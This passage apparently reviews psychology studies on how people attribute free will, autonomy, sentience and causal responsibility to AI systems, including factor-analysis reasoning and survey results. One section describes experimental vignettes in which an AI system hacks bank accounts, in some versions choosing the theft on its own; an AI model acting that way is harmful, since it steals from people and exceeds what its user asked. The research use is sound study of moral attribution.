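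List cites another study as a sign that the public mostly doubts that AI systems have free will. Astobiza (2023), in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, asked 25 volunteers in Spain whether a self-driving car "acted freely" when the man inside did not touch the wheel, and whether the man acted freely when he did touch it. The volunteers also judged whether a humanoid robot called Sophia and a team of human presenters could think, plan or feel fear. They credited the people with minds and free will more consistently than they did the machines.

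A sample of 25 is too small to support many conclusions about the public. The study also asked about freedom using a car and about minds using a robot, so it cannot show whether people who think a machine can plan also think the same machine is free.

### Autonomy with and without feelings

In a pilot study for *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) asked 100 US adults what they mean by "autonomy". Participants associated it with capacities including free will, independence from others, self-control, changing one's goals and making one's own choices. This is about as close as ordinary usage comes to the claim that the words name one process. But participants also associated free will, like emotions and self-awareness, with sentience, so it is not just another name for autonomy.

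The main experiments used a fictional AI assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion switches itself on when a breeze cools the room, much like a thermostat, but then drops its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat. In the sentient version, Corion enjoys the breeze.

Participants who read about only autonomy or only sentience tended to assume the other. In the first experiment, with 254 people, the autonomous Corion scored 75 out of 100 for autonomy and the non-autonomous one scored 12. The autonomous Corion also scored about 30 points higher for sentience, although the description did not mention feelings. In the second experiment, with 256 people, the sentient Corion scored about 37 points higher for autonomy than the non-sentient one.

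Two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, used descriptions covering every combination of autonomy and sentience, and participants clearly distinguished the two. In the larger experiment, the description of autonomy accounted for 62% of the variation in judged autonomy that the other parts of the design did not explain, and the description of sentience accounted for only 4%. For judged sentience, the description of sentience accounted for 62% and the description of autonomy for 2%.

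People apparently expect autonomy and sentience to occur together but can easily imagine one without the other, which fits the words having different meanings. The same method could test the five words in the one-process claim, but Pauketat and colleagues did not use it for that. Their autonomous Corion starts its own work, acts independently of others and sets its own goals, so the ratings cannot show whether people distinguish these three capacities.

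### Who caused the bank theft

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, examined how people share out causal responsibility between an AI system and its user. In their stories, an AI system makes money by hacking bank accounts. About 160 participants each read one of three versions and rated how far the AI and the user caused the losses, from 0 to 100:

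| Level of AI agency | Who chose what | AI | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The user chose the goal and the means | 62 | 82 |
| Medium | The user chose the goal and the AI chose the means | 80 | 51 |
| High | The AI chose both | 78 | 48 |

The AI's share rose when it chose the means, but did not rise further when it also chose the goal. With just over 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference. Even so, people may treat an agent that chooses only its subgoals much like one that sets its own final goals.

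These stories cannot separate agency from autonomy. Carro and Lagnado use the two words "almost interchangeably" because the only component of agency they varied was autonomy, in a sense close to the engineering one. Each increase in agency was therefore also an increase in autonomy. A version in which the AI could do far more but needed approval for each step would have separated the two.

Intention also changes between the versions, since the AI follows an order to steal in the first and comes up with the idea of stealing on its own in the second. In an earlier study of the medium version, 26% of participants' explanations referred to intent or foresight and 20% to autonomy, so people do give them as separate reasons. But Carro and Lagnado asked participants to rate causation, blame and foreseeability, not intention or autonomy.

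The ratings also depended on who did the hacking. Participants gave a causal score of 93 to a person who was told to make money and chose to hack the banks, and 80 to an AI that did the same. In another study, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had supplied only the goal, the tool scored 78, the model 69 and the user 25. People seem willing to divide responsibility among an agent's parts, at least when the story they read describes those parts separately.

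### Looking for a single dimension

A more direct test would be to have people rate many agents for intention, choice, autonomy and creativity, and then apply factor analysis. This is a statistical method for finding out whether a few underlying dimensions can account for many ratings. Each rating has a loading on each dimension, normally between −1 and 1, which measures how closely it follows that dimension. If there is only one dimension, then

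correlation between two ratings = loading of the first × loading of the second.

If ratings of intention, choice, autonomy and creativity all have a loading of 0.8 on one dimension, any two ratings should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If intention and choice instead have loadings of 0.8 on one dimension, and autonomy and creativity have loadings of 0.8 on a second, unrelated dimension, the correlation is still 0.64 within each pair but 0 between the pairs.

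*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarises the best-known study of this type, a 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues. People judged the mental faculties of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. Gray and colleagues found that the answers varied along two dimensions, agency (planning and acting) and experience (sensing and feeling). Other researchers have found one dimension or three. In one three-dimensional version, agency splits into planning and other cognitive capacities such as self-control.

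The distinction between agency and experience also affects other judgments. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), people judge machines more like they judge humans when they see more agency in them, but not when they see more experience. In the study by Nahmias and colleagues, by contrast, judgments about emotions mattered most for judgments about free will. Judgments about free will may therefore draw on both agency and experience, in which case "free will" is unlikely to be just another name for agency.

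These surveys cover the mind as a whole, and their designers did not set out to compare the words in the one-process claim. The free will scale that Nahmias and colleagues used provides some evidence. Its eight items cover choice, the ability to do otherwise and control over one's actions. Its Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently items vary together, was 0.84 out of a maximum of 1. So people who grant a robot alternatives usually grant it control as well. But the researchers picked these items because they expected them to belong together, and a scale can have a high alpha even if it measures two related things.

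Finding a single dimension would not prove that the words mean the same thing either, because the result depends on which agents people rate. A survey limited to people and stones might put autonomy and intention on one dimension, but a survey that also included random number generators and heavily supervised coding agents might not.

### What else affects the answers

Most of these experiments use vignettes, short written descriptions of imaginary agents. Researchers can stipulate in a vignette that a robot has feelings or sets its own goals, but they can't do this for a real system. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants judged existing language models on 40 mental capacities, and their answers depended on how the researchers had presented the models.

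Sytsma and Snater's *Supplemental Materials for "Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will"* lists "deliberate; intentional" among the dictionary senses of "conscious". Someone who says that free will takes conscious choice may therefore mean only that it takes deliberate choice, and the finding would then be more about intention than about feelings.

People also use mental words out of habit. In a study described in Scientific American, participants accepted a sentence in which a corporation "intends to release a new product this January" but rejected one in which it was experiencing great joy. They may have thought that a corporation really has intentions, or they may only have recognised a familiar phrase from business news. People who say that a coding agent "wants" to run the tests may be speaking in the same way. Judgments about particular acts may be a better guide than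 general statements. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) argue that people's judgments of a wrongdoer depend little on their general belief in free will, but do depend on their view of the wrongdoer's capacity to choose.

Attitudes to AI also changed while this research was under way. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) collected 3,500 responses from Americans in one survey in 2021 and two in 2023, and found that the belief that AI may harm people grew over that period. In the second Corion experiment, describing the assistant as sentient raised support for bans on advanced AI, but it lowered support in the third and had no effect in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest news coverage after the release of ChatGPT as one possible reason for the change between the second and third experiments.

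Longer use may change the answers again. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that people who talk to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, soon lose the impression that they are dealing with a real speaker, but that the impression lasts with large language models. A programmer who has supervised a bug-fixing agent for a year has seen it work unaided, misread instructions and occasionally find a fix she would not have thought of. She may use "autonomous", "intentional" and "original" quite differently from a volunteer who has read one paragraph about Corion.
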